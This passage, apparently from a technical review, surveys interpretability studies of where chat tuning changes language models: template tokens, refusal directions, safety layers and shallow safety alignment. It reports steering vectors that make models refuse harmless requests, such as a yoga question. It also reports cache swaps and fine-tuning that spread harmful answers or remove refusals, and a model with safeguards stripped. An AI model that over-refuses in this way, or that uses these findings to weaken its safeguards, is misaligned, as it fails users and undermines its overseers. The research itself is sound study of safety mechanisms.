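A count of latents doesn't show how much they affect the output. Minder and colleagues tested that with an intervention on 512 conversations, using replies written by the chat model:

1. Run both models on the whole conversation and record their activations at layer 13.
2. Build a mixed set of activations, taking the chat model's at every template token and the base model's at every other position, in the message and the reply.
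3. Pass this set through the remaining layers of the chat model.
4. At each reply position, measure the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the unmodified chat model.

The divergence averaged 0.239 over full replies and 0.507 over reply tokens 2 to 10. The researchers left out the first reply token because its divergence would be close to zero by construction. The model predicts that token from the last template token, where the test restores the chat model's own state.

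The baseline for these figures is the divergence when all activations at layer 13 come from the base model. The paper plots this baseline without giving its value, but we can estimate it from the text. Adding the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 latents to the base activations cut the early divergence by 50%, and the template test did as well or slightly better, which implies an early baseline of about 1.0. The early divergence was also more than three times the full-reply divergence, so the full-reply baseline is below about 0.35.

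| Activations at layer 13 | Reply tokens 2–10 | Full reply |
|---|---|---|
| Base model at all positions | about 1.0 (estimate) | below about 0.35 (estimate) |
| Chat model at template tokens, base model elsewhere | 0.507 | 0.239 |
| Reduction from template tokens | about half | at most about a third |
| Reduction from all crosscoder latents, at all positions | 78% | 59% |

This effect is large given that template tokens are a small part of a conversation. The Cramer's Rule prompt has eight. The effect fades over longer replies, where most positions are reply tokens and the test gives all of them base activations.

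The percentages cover only part of the difference between the two models. Layers above 13 come from the chat model even in the baseline, so whatever post-training changed there is left out. The baseline may also exaggerate the importance of the template. The turn markers are unfamiliar to the base model, so its activations there may be unusually poor input for the chat model's upper layers, and part of the improvement could come from removing those activations.

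The test also doesn't show where the weights changed. By layer 13, the state at the final line break ($n+5$) already contains information from the question. If tuning changed how the lower layers process the question, part of that change would appear in the test as an effect of the template. Separating these possibilities requires patching at different positions and depths, and testing the weights separately.

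### Who wrote the text?

Laubrock ran such tests on prompts without any template tokens. Each prompt contains a short instruction and a German text, asks whether a human or an AI wrote the text, and ends with the cue "Antwort:" (answer). The score is the log-probability of "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human). The human texts were students' chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries, and all had AI-written counterparts.

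The models contained the information needed to answer correctly. On the 238 textbook summaries, linear probes (simple classifiers trained on the activations) reached a median $d'$ of 3.70, meaning they ranked an AI text above a human one in over 99% of pairs. The models' own answers were far worse, at 62% for the Apertus 1.5 base model and 49% after SFT. For OLMo 2, the figure fell from 47% to 36%. Across six model families and all three kinds of text, post-training lowered $d'$ by 0.34 on average.

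Stitching suggested that the decline came from the lower layers. With its first 8 of 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT model, Apertus scored a $d'$ of 0.59, at least as good as the base model's 0.43. With the two models swapped, it scored −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first 6 SFT layers were enough to reproduce the full decline, but undoing it took the first 16 base layers. The result was less clear on the short chat messages, where the early base layers removed most of the effect of SFT but the early SFT layers alone didn't produce it.

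Laubrock exchanged residual streams between the base and SFT checkpoints to find the positions involved. The table gives $d'$ on the textbook summaries after an exchange at layer 16. For the text's own states in OLMo 2, it gives the range over all twelve layers tested.

| Model that gives the answer | Apertus 1.5 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| Base model with SFT states at the text | 0.43 | −0.17 to −0.05 |
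| Base model with SFT states after the text | −0.42 | −0.61 |
| SFT model | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| SFT model with base states at the text | −0.11 | −0.61 to −0.44 |
| SFT model with base states after the text | 0.41 | 0.04 |

Swapping the states at the question and answer cue, which follow the text, transferred the whole difference or more, while swapping the text's own states had almost no effect. On the short chat messages, most of this effect came from the answer cue and little came from the words of the question.

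In Apertus, moving the text's own states from the SFT model into the base model accounted for 22% to 46% of the difference at layers 2 to 12, and for none of it from layer 14 on. In OLMo 2, moving them had no effect at any layer. Below layer 12, part of the difference was instead at the instruction before the text, which already names the two possible answers.

The stitching and patching results are consistent if SFT changed weights in the lower layers and the effects of those changes had reached the question and answer cue by the middle layers.

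Probes gave a similar result. A probe trained on the text positions of one checkpoint worked almost as well on the other, with an average loss in $d'$ of at most 0.15 at any depth. At the last prompt position, the average loss reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. The text probes for newspaper segments and textbook summaries mostly scored the maximum, where small changes don't show, so this comparison is informative mainly for the chat messages.

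### Is the negated statement true?

Post-training made models worse at judging authorship, and most started out close to chance. Laubrock repeated the tests on a judgement that post-training improved, which was whether a negated statement such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true. Probes on the last prompt position separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model. But in its answers, OLMo 2's base model ranked only 71% of the 748 pairs correctly, and Apertus's only 27%. After SFT, the two models ranked 99% and 100% correctly.

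Here the weights responsible for the improvement are in the middle of the network. In both models, the improvement remained when the first 8 layers came from the base model but disappeared when the first 16 did. The patching results differ more between models. The table shows how much of the improvement the base model gained from the post-trained model's states, first at the statement alone and then at the positions after it.

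| Model | Layers | Largest share from the statement's states | Share from the states after the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 82% (layer 12) | 97% at layer 16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 45% (layer 12) | 100% at layer 20 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 32 | 23% (layer 14) | 96% at layer 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 19% (layer 11) | 97% at layer 20 |

In all four models, the states after the statement carried the improvement from about the middle of the network on. In OLMo 2, the statement's own states carried most of it a few layers earlier, so SFT had changed how the model represents a negated sentence. This didn't depend on the question coming first, since the statement's states still transferred 75% of the improvement at layer 12 when the statement came before the question.

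A position can be important even if its states transfer only a small share of the improvement in one direction. In Gemma 3 4B, the changed statement states were necessary for the improvement but far from sufficient. Giving the base model the chat model's statement states produced only 19% of the improvement, but giving the chat model the base model's statement states at layer 11 lowered its $d'$ from 3.42 to 0.09. The Gemma results are less certain than the others because the base models put only 19% and 26% of their probability on the two permitted answers.

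The two judgements may differ in direction because of the training data. Laubrock searched the SFT data of OLMo 2 and a sample of Apertus's and found many requests to judge statements as true or false, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. He also fine-tuned OLMo 2's base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 authorship judgements of news articles. With correct labels, $d'$ on new articles from the same source rose to 4.28, compared with 0.13 with random labels. The probes at the text positions changed little. On the short chat messages, the same training lowered $d'$ to −0.58, because the features that mark AI-written news don't mark AI-written chat in the same way.

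### Exchanging the key-value cache

Exchanging the key-value cache tests what earlier positions contribute across all layers, which a patch at one layer cannot do. Each attention layer computes a key and a value for every position, and the model caches these vectors as it generates text. Later positions can use earlier ones only through these vectors, so replacing the cache replaces everything that earlier positions pass on. The receiving model still processes each new token with its own weights.

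Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, swapped KV caches between a starting model and fine-tuned versions of it. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and trained a LoRA adapter for each of twelve narrow behaviours. The starting models were already chat models, so the results show the effect of further fine-tuning, not the change from base to chat model.

| Behaviour | Starting model with the fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model with the starting cache |
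|---|---|---|
| Conventions, such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests | mostly appears | mostly disappears |
| Dispositions, such as agreeing with false claims or giving harmful answers | often appears | mostly disappears |
| Capabilities, such as extracting data as JSON or transcribing Georgian phonetically | mostly doesn't appear | mostly remains |

For example, after training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 7.2% of unrelated questions. The starting model gave none on its own, but it gave harmful answers in 4.8% of cases when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both prompt and reply. Training seems to have stored a disposition in the processed prompt that the starting model's weights could already use.

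Loos and Eberle then extended the exchanged cache one token at a time and measured how close the receiving model's predictions came to each of the two originals. With $\bar D_F$ and $\bar D_S$ for its average KL divergence from the fine-tuned and the starting model, the score is

$$s = \frac{\bar D_S}{\bar D_F + \bar D_S}$$

which is 0 if the predictions match the starting model and 1 if they match the fine-tuned one.

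In Qwen2.5-7B, the score for several behaviours jumped at a few tokens of the default system prompt, including the name "Qwen" and the comma after it. The user's message added little. The template tokens after the message, especially the last one, raised the score again. This second rise was larger for dispositions than for most conventions. Qwen3.5-4B has no system prompt. When its exchanged cache ended with the user's message, the score for conventions and dispositions was still between 0.02 and 0.17. Nearly the whole shift came from the nine template tokens that follow.

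The last template token affects more of the reply than its first word. In the exchange that covered the whole prompt, the first reply token still came from the receiving model's own output scores, so the exchanged key and value at the last template token could affect only later reply tokens.

How much a fine-tuned model depends on its own cache varies with the training. With LoRA at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, Qwen2.5-7B stopped answering in German when it received the starting model's cache for all but the last prompt token. At $2 \times 10^{-4}$, it still answered in German 86% of the time with the same cache swap. With full fine-tuning at $3 \times 10^{-5}$, it did so 97% of the time, and the starting model answered in German only 21% of the time when given the fine-tuned model's cache. After stronger training, the behaviour depended much less on the cached prompt and more on the weights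 used to generate the reply. Chat tuning usually updates all weights on far more data, so chat-tuned models may depend less on the cache than these LoRA-tuned models do.

Zhiwei Lin and colleagues (2026), cited by Loos and Eberle, gave chat models the cache of their own base model and found that most became more harmful. This suggests that some of the changes from safety training are also in the processed prompt.

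The capability results describe what ordinary fine-tuning does. They don't show a limit on what the cache can do, since other researchers have trained caches directly for reasoning tasks and matched the accuracy of fine-tuning.

### Why would the change concentrate there?

Rarity in pretraining may contribute to the concentration at template tokens in the Gemma result. The turn markers were unfamiliar input for the base model, so training could have given them new functions without disturbing anything the model had learned. But rarity isn't necessary for a concentration, because both later studies found one without it. Laubrock used plain text, and Loos and Eberle started from chat models already trained on many examples of the template. For the Llama crosscoders, Minder and colleagues replaced several markers with ordinary tokens such as "####", because the originals had very different embeddings.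 They still found chat-only latents, but they didn't compare the two kinds of token in the same model.

Template tokens also recur in every training example, and a change at these positions affects every conversation, unlike a change at a rare word such as "Cramer". The best evidence that recurrence matters comes from the system-prompt tokens in Qwen2.5-7B, which were also identical in all training examples. They come before the user's message, so they can't contain anything about it, and they are far from the reply. Loos and Eberle describe a related experiment by Jiachen Zhao and colleagues (2026), in which a penalty during training kept the keys and values at template positions close to their original values. The penalty reduced the spread of harmful behaviour to unrelated questions, which supports a causal role for these positions, though not specifically for their recurrence. Models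 also attend strongly to the first tokens of any text, which could help explain why the system prompt matters. A direct test would vary the wording of the system prompt and template during fine-tuning and check whether the jumps disappear.

A third possibility is that the tokens after the message matter because they can draw on all of it. Anything that depends on the complete message, such as whether a claim in it is false, can only be computed at its last token or later. Laubrock's results support this, since the states after the text carried the change from the middle layers on, even though none of them were at template tokens. The layout of the prompt made some difference. When the question came before the text, the few tokens of "Antwort:" transferred the whole change in one of four exchanges at layer 16 and 42% to 49% in the others. The rest of the change depended on several positions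 jointly.

Finally, these tokens come immediately before the reply. With SFT masking, the last of them produces the first prediction that counts towards the loss, and every later reply token can attend to it. The jump at this token in the cache experiments fits this explanation but fits the previous one equally well, because the last prompt token both follows the whole message and precedes the reply. Inserting a long stretch of neutral text between the message and the reply during fine-tuning would help distinguish the two explanations. The change could appear anywhere in that stretch if access to the message matters, but should stay next to the reply if closeness to the reply matters.

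## Where in the prompt is the decision to refuse formed?

In chat models, the decision to refuse seems to form at the template tokens between the user's message and the reply, usually in the middle layers. By the last token of the message, the models' internal states already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Most of this evidence comes from chat models alone, so it shows where researchers can read the decision, which may not be where post-training changed the network most.

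### The refusal direction

In 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues looked for a single direction in the residual stream that controls refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. At every layer $l$ and every post-instruction position $i$, they subtracted one average activation from the other:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \text{mean}\big(x_i^{(l)} \mid \text{harmful}\big) - \text{mean}\big(x_i^{(l)} \mid \text{harmless}\big)$$

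They kept the candidate vector with the strongest effect on refusal, provided it had little effect on harmless prompts. Adding this vector to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous".

The best candidate direction came from the last template token in nine of the 13 models. In Gemma 2B it came from the second-to-last token, the word "model", and in Yi 6B and both Llama 3 models it came from the fifth-to-last. In the Llama 3 models, that token is the end-of-turn marker immediately after the user's message, so the direction is already present there.

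The method gives limited evidence about where the decision to refuse forms. The search covered only post-instruction tokens, so it could not have picked a position inside the message. The researchers also added the vector at every token position, so its success doesn't prove that the decision forms at the position the vector came from.

Later researchers have questioned whether there is only one such direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that control refusal, according to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unclear requests and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, but adding any of them had much the same effect on behaviour.

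### Harmful or refused?

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. Researchers can't tell which from ordinary requests, because chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues therefore studied harmful requests that models answered and harmless ones that they refused. Llama 3, for instance, refused to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", which is about a trading strategy.

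They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct at the last instruction token and the last post-instruction token ($n$ and $n+5$ in the Cramer's Rule prompt). The procedure was the same at both positions:

1. At each layer, average the states of harmful requests that the model refuses, giving $\mu_{\text{refused harmful}}$. Do the same for harmless requests that it answers, giving $\mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}$.
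2. For each mistake, take the state $h$ and calculate its cluster score:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

3. Average the scores for each kind of mistake.

A state with a cosine of 0.7 to the first average and 0.5 to the second scores 0.2, which places it with the refused harmful requests. The question about options should have a negative score if the states reflect harmfulness and a positive score if they reflect refusal.

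| Mistake | Score at the last instruction token | Score at the last post-instruction token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | mostly positive | mostly negative |
| Harmless request, refused | mostly negative | mostly positive |

The score follows the harmfulness of the request at the end of the message, but about five template tokens later it follows whether the model is about to refuse. The refusal pattern appears in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2.

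Some of the contrast between the two positions may reflect the choice of requests. For the last instruction token, the team could use harmful requests that a model answers when the prompt stops there. For the last template token, they needed ones that it answers with the full template, and these came largely from a different dataset. A further analysis of Llama 2, which scores each request at both positions and averages over layers, supports the main result. Harmless requests that the model refused had clearly negative harmfulness scores, and many, but not all, of the harmful requests it answered had positive scores.

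### Separating the two directions by experiment

Zhao, Huang and colleagues then extracted two directions, one for harmfulness at the last instruction token and one for refusal at the last post-instruction token. Each is the difference between two cluster averages, as in the work on 13 models. The two directions have little in common, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2, but adding either one to a harmless request can make a model refuse. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

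To tell the two effects apart, the researchers designed a task in which the model should say yes if it judges a request harmful. After the request, the prompt asks whether the request could cause harm and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The table shows the results for harmless requests.

| Direction added | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with the question about harm |
|---|---|---|
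| None | answers the request | "No" |
| Harmfulness | often refuses | moves towards "Certainly" |
| Refusal | refuses | mostly stays at "No" |

Steering along the harmfulness direction on a harmless request changes the model's answer as if the request were harmful, while steering along the refusal direction does not. On harmful requests, steering against the harmfulness direction makes the model answer as if the request were harmless, and steering against the refusal direction again lacks this effect.

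The experiment shows clearly that the two directions have different effects. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm. "No" is a negative way to open a reply, so the refusal direction may raise its probability directly, which would hide any change in the judgement. The team also added both vectors across all the tokens of the request, so the experiment can't show that the two directions act at different positions. The evidence that harmfulness and refusal are represented at different tokens comes from the cluster scores.

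The refusal directions were also nearly the same across categories of harm, such as illegal activity or physical harm, while the harmfulness directions varied more. This is compatible with the 11 distinct refusal directions described earlier, since some of those came from refusals that had nothing to do with harm.

### From the message to the template

If harmfulness is readable at the end of the message and refusal at the end of the template, information must pass between those positions. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that safety decisions in chat models are "template-anchored", meaning that they rely mainly on information the template tokens have gathered from the message. They studied six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using pairs of harmful and harmless requests with the same number of tokens.

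Their first measurement concerns attention. For each attention head, they added up the attention that the last prompt token pays to a region $R$, either the message or the template after it, and compared the two kinds of request:

$$\delta_R = \alpha_R^{\text{harmful}} - \alpha_R^{\text{harmless}}$$

If a head puts 30% of its attention on the template for harmless requests and 45% for harmful ones, the shift is 0.15. In all six models, large shifts towards the template were more common than large shifts away from it. One head in layer 17 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct attended to the word "tea" in a harmless request, but to the word "assistant" in the template in a harmful one.

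To test whether each region affects the outcome, which attention alone can't show, Leong and colleagues swapped the value vectors (the content that attention heads pass on) between the harmful and harmless prompt of each pair, one region at a time. They used a linear probe on the final state at the last prompt token to measure how much of the difference between the prompts each swap transferred. In the template region, swapping a small number of heads transferred a large share of the difference. Swaps in the message region transferred little, and in most models they transferred far less than template swaps no matter how many heads were included.

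The message can still matter, because exchanging its values changes only what the last token reads from it directly. The other template tokens keep the information they gathered earlier. The result therefore suggests that the first template tokens collect information from the message and the last one reads it from them. In at least some models, the last token also reads from the message directly. In Qwen 1.8B Chat, Arditi and colleagues found that the eight heads contributing most to the refusal direction at the last token normally attend to the message itself.

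Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, traced the same route through individual features. A sparse autoencoder is a dictionary of features like a crosscoder, but for one model. In the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, features for specific harms respond to words in the message, such as "overdosing", while features more directly tied to refusal are most active on the template tokens at the end of the prompt. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for a much larger set of random features. Harm features thus drive a good part of the refusal signal, though some of the drop in Llama isn't specific to harm.

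### What happens without the template tokens?

When Zhao, Huang and colleagues left out the post-instruction tokens, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2. They conclude that models may not form refusal signals until they have processed these tokens. This is too strong as a general rule, because all three models still refused most of the requests without them.

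Yeo and colleagues raise a different objection. They also found far fewer refusals without the closing template tokens, but after a closer look they attributed the drop to unfamiliar input and not necessarily to a missing refusal signal. Chat models have rarely, if ever, had to reply to a prompt in which the user's turn doesn't end, so they might continue the user's sentence or produce text that makes little sense. Researchers usually count refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot", so they would record both outcomes as failures to refuse.

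The objection accounts for only part of the effect. Yeo and colleagues also measured the refusal features directly and found them much less active when the template tokens were missing. But unfamiliar input could weaken these features too. Checking how often harmless requests still get sensible answers without the template would show how much of the drop is a general breakdown.

### The same signal later in the reply

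*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) provides a test of whether the template tokens carry the signal only because they come right after the message. The researchers inserted the assistant header, the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, partway through a reply. They sampled harmful and harmless replies every 25 tokens, up to 500, and trained a linear classifier on the model's state at the inserted header. It identified harmful conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy in several model families. A classifier trained on the latest reply token did consistently worse.

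The choice of token mattered even at the same place in the text. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tokens from the assistant header gave a clearer signal than an inserted line break, and the word "assistant" was often the best of them. Closeness to the user's message therefore can't be the only reason the signal appears at template tokens. Training seems to have made the model gather evidence about harm at these particular tokens, although an experiment on chat models alone can't show how much of this the model already did before chat tuning.

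The high accuracy applies to the whole conversation so far, including a reply that may be harmful. A two-dimensional plot of layer 15 directly after the prompt showed harmful and harmless cases mixed together. This can be consistent with the clear clusters that Zhao, Huang and colleagues found at the end of the template, because those clusters depend on whether the model refuses. A plot sorted by harmfulness would mix them wherever a model refuses a harmless prompt or complies with a harmful one. Reducing thousands of dimensions to two can also hide a separation that a linear classifier would find.

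Leong and colleagues found a similar continuity without inserting anything. They trained probes to detect harmfulness on the template tokens of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and applied them to the first 50 tokens of its replies. Probes from the middle layers, such as layer 14, still distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones with fairly high accuracy.

### Safety layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the layers at which a chat model begins to process harmful requests differently. They put every request into the same plain-text template, so the last token, and its embedding, were always identical. At each layer they then compared the angle between the states for a harmless and a harmful request with the angle between two harmless ones:

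$$\text{gap}^{(l)} = \text{mean}\big[\angle(\text{harmless}, \text{harmful}) - \angle(\text{harmless}, \text{harmless}')\big]$$

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma 2B and Phi-3-mini, the gap was close to zero in the first layers, widened quickly over several consecutive layers and then levelled off. Li and colleagues call the middle layers that matter most for security "safety layers". In Llama 3, their first estimate was layers 7 to 12. Multiplying the weights of these layers by 1.2 reduced the number of harmful requests the model was inclined to answer from 29 to 9, so the layers influence refusal as well as reflecting it. The gap appeared even with a template that wasn't the models' own, so the signal doesn't depend entirely on the turn markers from training.

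Several of the other studies also used 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, which have 32 layers. Layer numbers may differ by one between studies, because some researchers count from zero.

| Study | What it located | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | first estimate of the safety layers | 7–12 | 0.22–0.38 |
| Zhao, Huang and colleagues | where adding the harmfulness direction works best | 9 | 0.28 |
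| Zhao, Huang and colleagues | where adding the refusal direction works best | 11 | 0.34 |
| Yeo and colleagues (Llama 3.1) | best refusal direction | 11 | 0.34 |
| Arditi and colleagues | best refusal direction | 12 | 0.38 |
| Leong and colleagues | a harmfulness probe that also works on replies | 14 | 0.44 |

The agreement is good for methods this different, but it doesn't carry over to other models, so a general statement can't be much more precise than "the middle of the network." In Gemma-2-2B, Yeo and colleagues found the best refusal direction at layer 15 of 26, a depth of 0.58. Across the 13 models Arditi and colleagues studied, the depth ranged from 0.26 in Llama-2 70B to 0.78 in Qwen 72B, though their search excluded the last fifth of the layers.

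### Is this where tuning changed the model?

A harmfulness signal at the last instruction token of a chat model may predate post-training. If the base model already distinguished harmful from harmless text at the end of a message, post-training would only have to connect that distinction to a refusal. A study of the chat model alone would find the signal whether or not the base model had it.

Two of the studies also examined base models, and they appear to disagree. Arditi and colleagues took the refusal directions of four chat models and measured how strongly the corresponding base models expressed them. Harmful prompts aligned with these directions and harmless prompts did not, much as in the chat models. Arditi and colleagues conclude that post-training uses a representation the base model already has. Li and colleagues repeated their angle measurement on the base versions of Llama 2,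 Llama 3 and Gemma, found no noticeable gap at any layer, and concluded that safety layers are a direct result of alignment training.

Comparing the angles between states can miss a difference that projecting them onto a single direction would detect. Suppose every state has a shared part of length 9 and a prompt-specific part of length 4, with all these parts at right angles to one another. Any two harmless prompts are then 33.4° apart. If harmful prompts have an extra component of length 1.5 in one further direction, a harmless and a harmful prompt are 34.4° apart. This 1° gap would be nearly invisible in the angle curves, but projecting the states onto that direction would separate the two groups perfectly. If post-training lengthened the component to 6, the gap would grow to about 11°. Li and colleagues' result therefore shows only that the distinction between harmful and harmless requests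 makes up a small part of a base model's state, and the model may still distinguish them.

The studies also used different positions. Arditi and colleagues measured both models at a line break directly after the request, with no closing template, while Li and colleagues measured them at the end of a template. Both results would follow if the base model already represents harmfulness at the end of the message and post-training strengthens the signal at the tokens after it. This explanation would also fit the chat-only latents on Gemma's template tokens, but neither study compared the two positions in the same pair of models.

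The autoencoder study gives some further support to the view that post-training builds on existing representations. The study trained its dictionary for Gemma on the base model's activations, yet the dictionary reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86. Further training on chat data raised the similarity to 0.98.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues made one comparison before and after training, although it started from chat models. Additional fine-tuning made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused, but the harmfulness scores at the last instruction token barely changed. They report similar results for the refusal representation. Fine-tuning can thus change whether a model refuses while leaving both signals nearly intact, so the change must lie elsewhere, perhaps in how later layers or reply tokens use those signals.

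## Where in the reply do the two models diverge?

When a base model and its chat version process the same reply, their predictions usually differ most at the first few tokens. After that they mostly agree, except at scattered words that set the tone or structure of the answer. Some training methods, however, extend the difference much further into the reply.

### Ranking the chat model's words under the base model

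Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, introduced a simple way to find these positions:

1. The chat model answers a prompt, always choosing its most likely next token.
2. The base model reads the same prompt and reply.
3. At each position, the researcher looks up how highly the base model ranked the token that the chat model chose. The position is unshifted if the rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is lower than that.

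The table applies this to an invented reply to the question about Cramer's Rule.

| Reply token | Base model's first choice | Rank of the reply token | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | What | 60 | shifted |
| ! | , | 2 | marginal |
| Cramer | Cramer | 1 | unshifted |
| 's | 's | 1 | unshifted |
| Rule | Rule | 1 | unshifted |
| solves | is | 3 | marginal |
| linear | linear | 1 | unshifted |
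| systems | systems | 1 | unshifted |
| using | using | 1 | unshifted |
| determinants | determinants | 1 | unshifted |

Seven of the ten tokens are unshifted, two are marginal and one is shifted. The base model would probably have begun with another question, but after "Sure!" nearly every content word is its top prediction.

For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, Lin and colleagues found that 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and another 14.5% marginal, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The remaining 7.8% were shifted, slightly more than the 5% to 7% they give for all three of their 7B model pairs. The chat models in the other two pairs were trained with SFT alone, and similar words shifted in all three pairs.

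Many of the shifted tokens opened a reply ("Thank", "Hello"), introduced a list ("Here") or signaled a warning or refusal ("However", "cannot", "sorry"). Facts mostly appeared at unshifted positions. The two models' predictions also grew closer as the reply went on. KL divergence fell, and soon after the fifth token, the chat model's chosen token had an average rank better than 5 in the base model's predictions. Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches the style of an assistant, while the knowledge comes from pretraining.

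The counts are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem, because they weight all positions equally. A "cannot" near the start may determine the next 300 tokens, yet it counts as only one shifted position out of 300. Ranks also don't show how much a probability changed. If the base model gives "Cramer" a probability of 20% and the chat model gives it 95%, the token counts as unshifted as long as it ranks first in both. The KL divergence at that position is still about 1.3 nats if all other tokens are grouped as one outcome.

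### Disagreement where the base model is uncertain

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) found that the base model's uncertainty predicts where the chat model will differ. The paper compared Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B with their chat versions on maths problems, knowledge questions and open-ended instructions. When Llama-2-70B gave its top token a probability below 0.1 on maths problems, the chat model chose a different token over 90% of the time. The 11% of positions with a top probability below 0.5 included more than 80% of the positions where the chat model chose a different token.

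We should expect part of this relationship between any two models. A tiny change can reorder a base model's ten best candidates if their probabilities are almost equal, but only a large change can put another token ahead of one with a probability of 0.95. Uncertainty therefore shows where the base model's prediction is easy to change, which may not be where training changed the model's computation most.

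Fei and colleagues also tested whether these positions matter for the answers. They had a large base model write the reply, but a much smaller chat model supplied the next word whenever the base model's top probability fell below a threshold (0.3 or 0.4). The scores are averages over eleven benchmarks.

| Family | Small chat model alone | Large base model alone | Large base model with inserted words | Large chat model |
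|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B and 70B) | 42.5 | 33.8 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 (2B and 27B) | 55.7 | 12.4 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (1B and 7B) | 31.3 | 28.9 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

The small model supplied only about 10% of the tokens, yet the combination did about as well as the large chat model. This is better evidence than a count of shifted tokens because it shows that changing a few words can be enough to change the result. But the benchmarks mostly test whether a model can reach a short correct answer, and the large base models probably scored so poorly partly because they didn't follow the instruction at all.

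### KL divergence by position

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards had been removed. They ran the requests and answers through Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and their chat versions, then calculated the KL divergence between each base model and its chat version at each token position in the answer. In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

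Post-training changes the base model's predictions mainly over the first few output tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. The refusals are highly uniform. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma's chat version began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

Divergence falls over the course of the reply in both studies, but this means different things. Lin and colleagues used replies written by the chat model, so low divergence late in the reply means that the base model could have continued a good answer in much the same way. Qi and colleagues used harmful answers that the chat model would almost never begin, so low divergence means that, partway through such an answer, the chat model predicts much the same harmful text as the base model.

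Qi and colleagues also write that most of the KL "budget" goes to the first few tokens. For whole replies, the divergence is the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over replies from the chat model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_c(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_b(y \mid x)\big) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim p_c}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_c(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_b(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

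Even when the divergence peaks at the start, later tokens may contribute more to this sum. If the first five tokens average 2 nats each and the next 295 average 0.05, the opening contributes 10 nats and the rest 14.75. The harmful answers also came from a third model, so adding up their divergences wouldn't give the total in this formula. The curves, like the threefold early divergence in Gemma 2 2B described earlier, show only where the difference per token is largest.

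### Position or choice of word?

Replies tend to open with words such as "Sure" and "Here", so a peak in divergence at the start could come from the position or from the words that usually occur there. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these two causes in Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model. It compared the model with a copy given an additional safety instruction, using the unmodified model's own replies to 500 harmful prompts. The divergence spiked within the first 10 tokens and declined after about the 30th.

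Fu and colleagues split the divergence of each of the ten highest-divergence tokens into a baseline for its position and an excess specific to the token. For example, if the second position averaged 0.5 nats and "Sure" had 2.0 nats there, the baseline would be 0.5 and the excess 1.5. The excess was larger than the baseline. The ten tokens included the compliant openers "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and formatting marks such as the asterisks for bold text.

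This suggests that the word matters as well as its position. But these ten tokens were chosen for their high divergence, so a large excess is partly due to selection. A split over all tokens would show how much of the early peak is due to position. The experiment also measures the effect of an instruction on one model, which may differ from the effect of chat tuning on a base model.

### Why the opening affects so much

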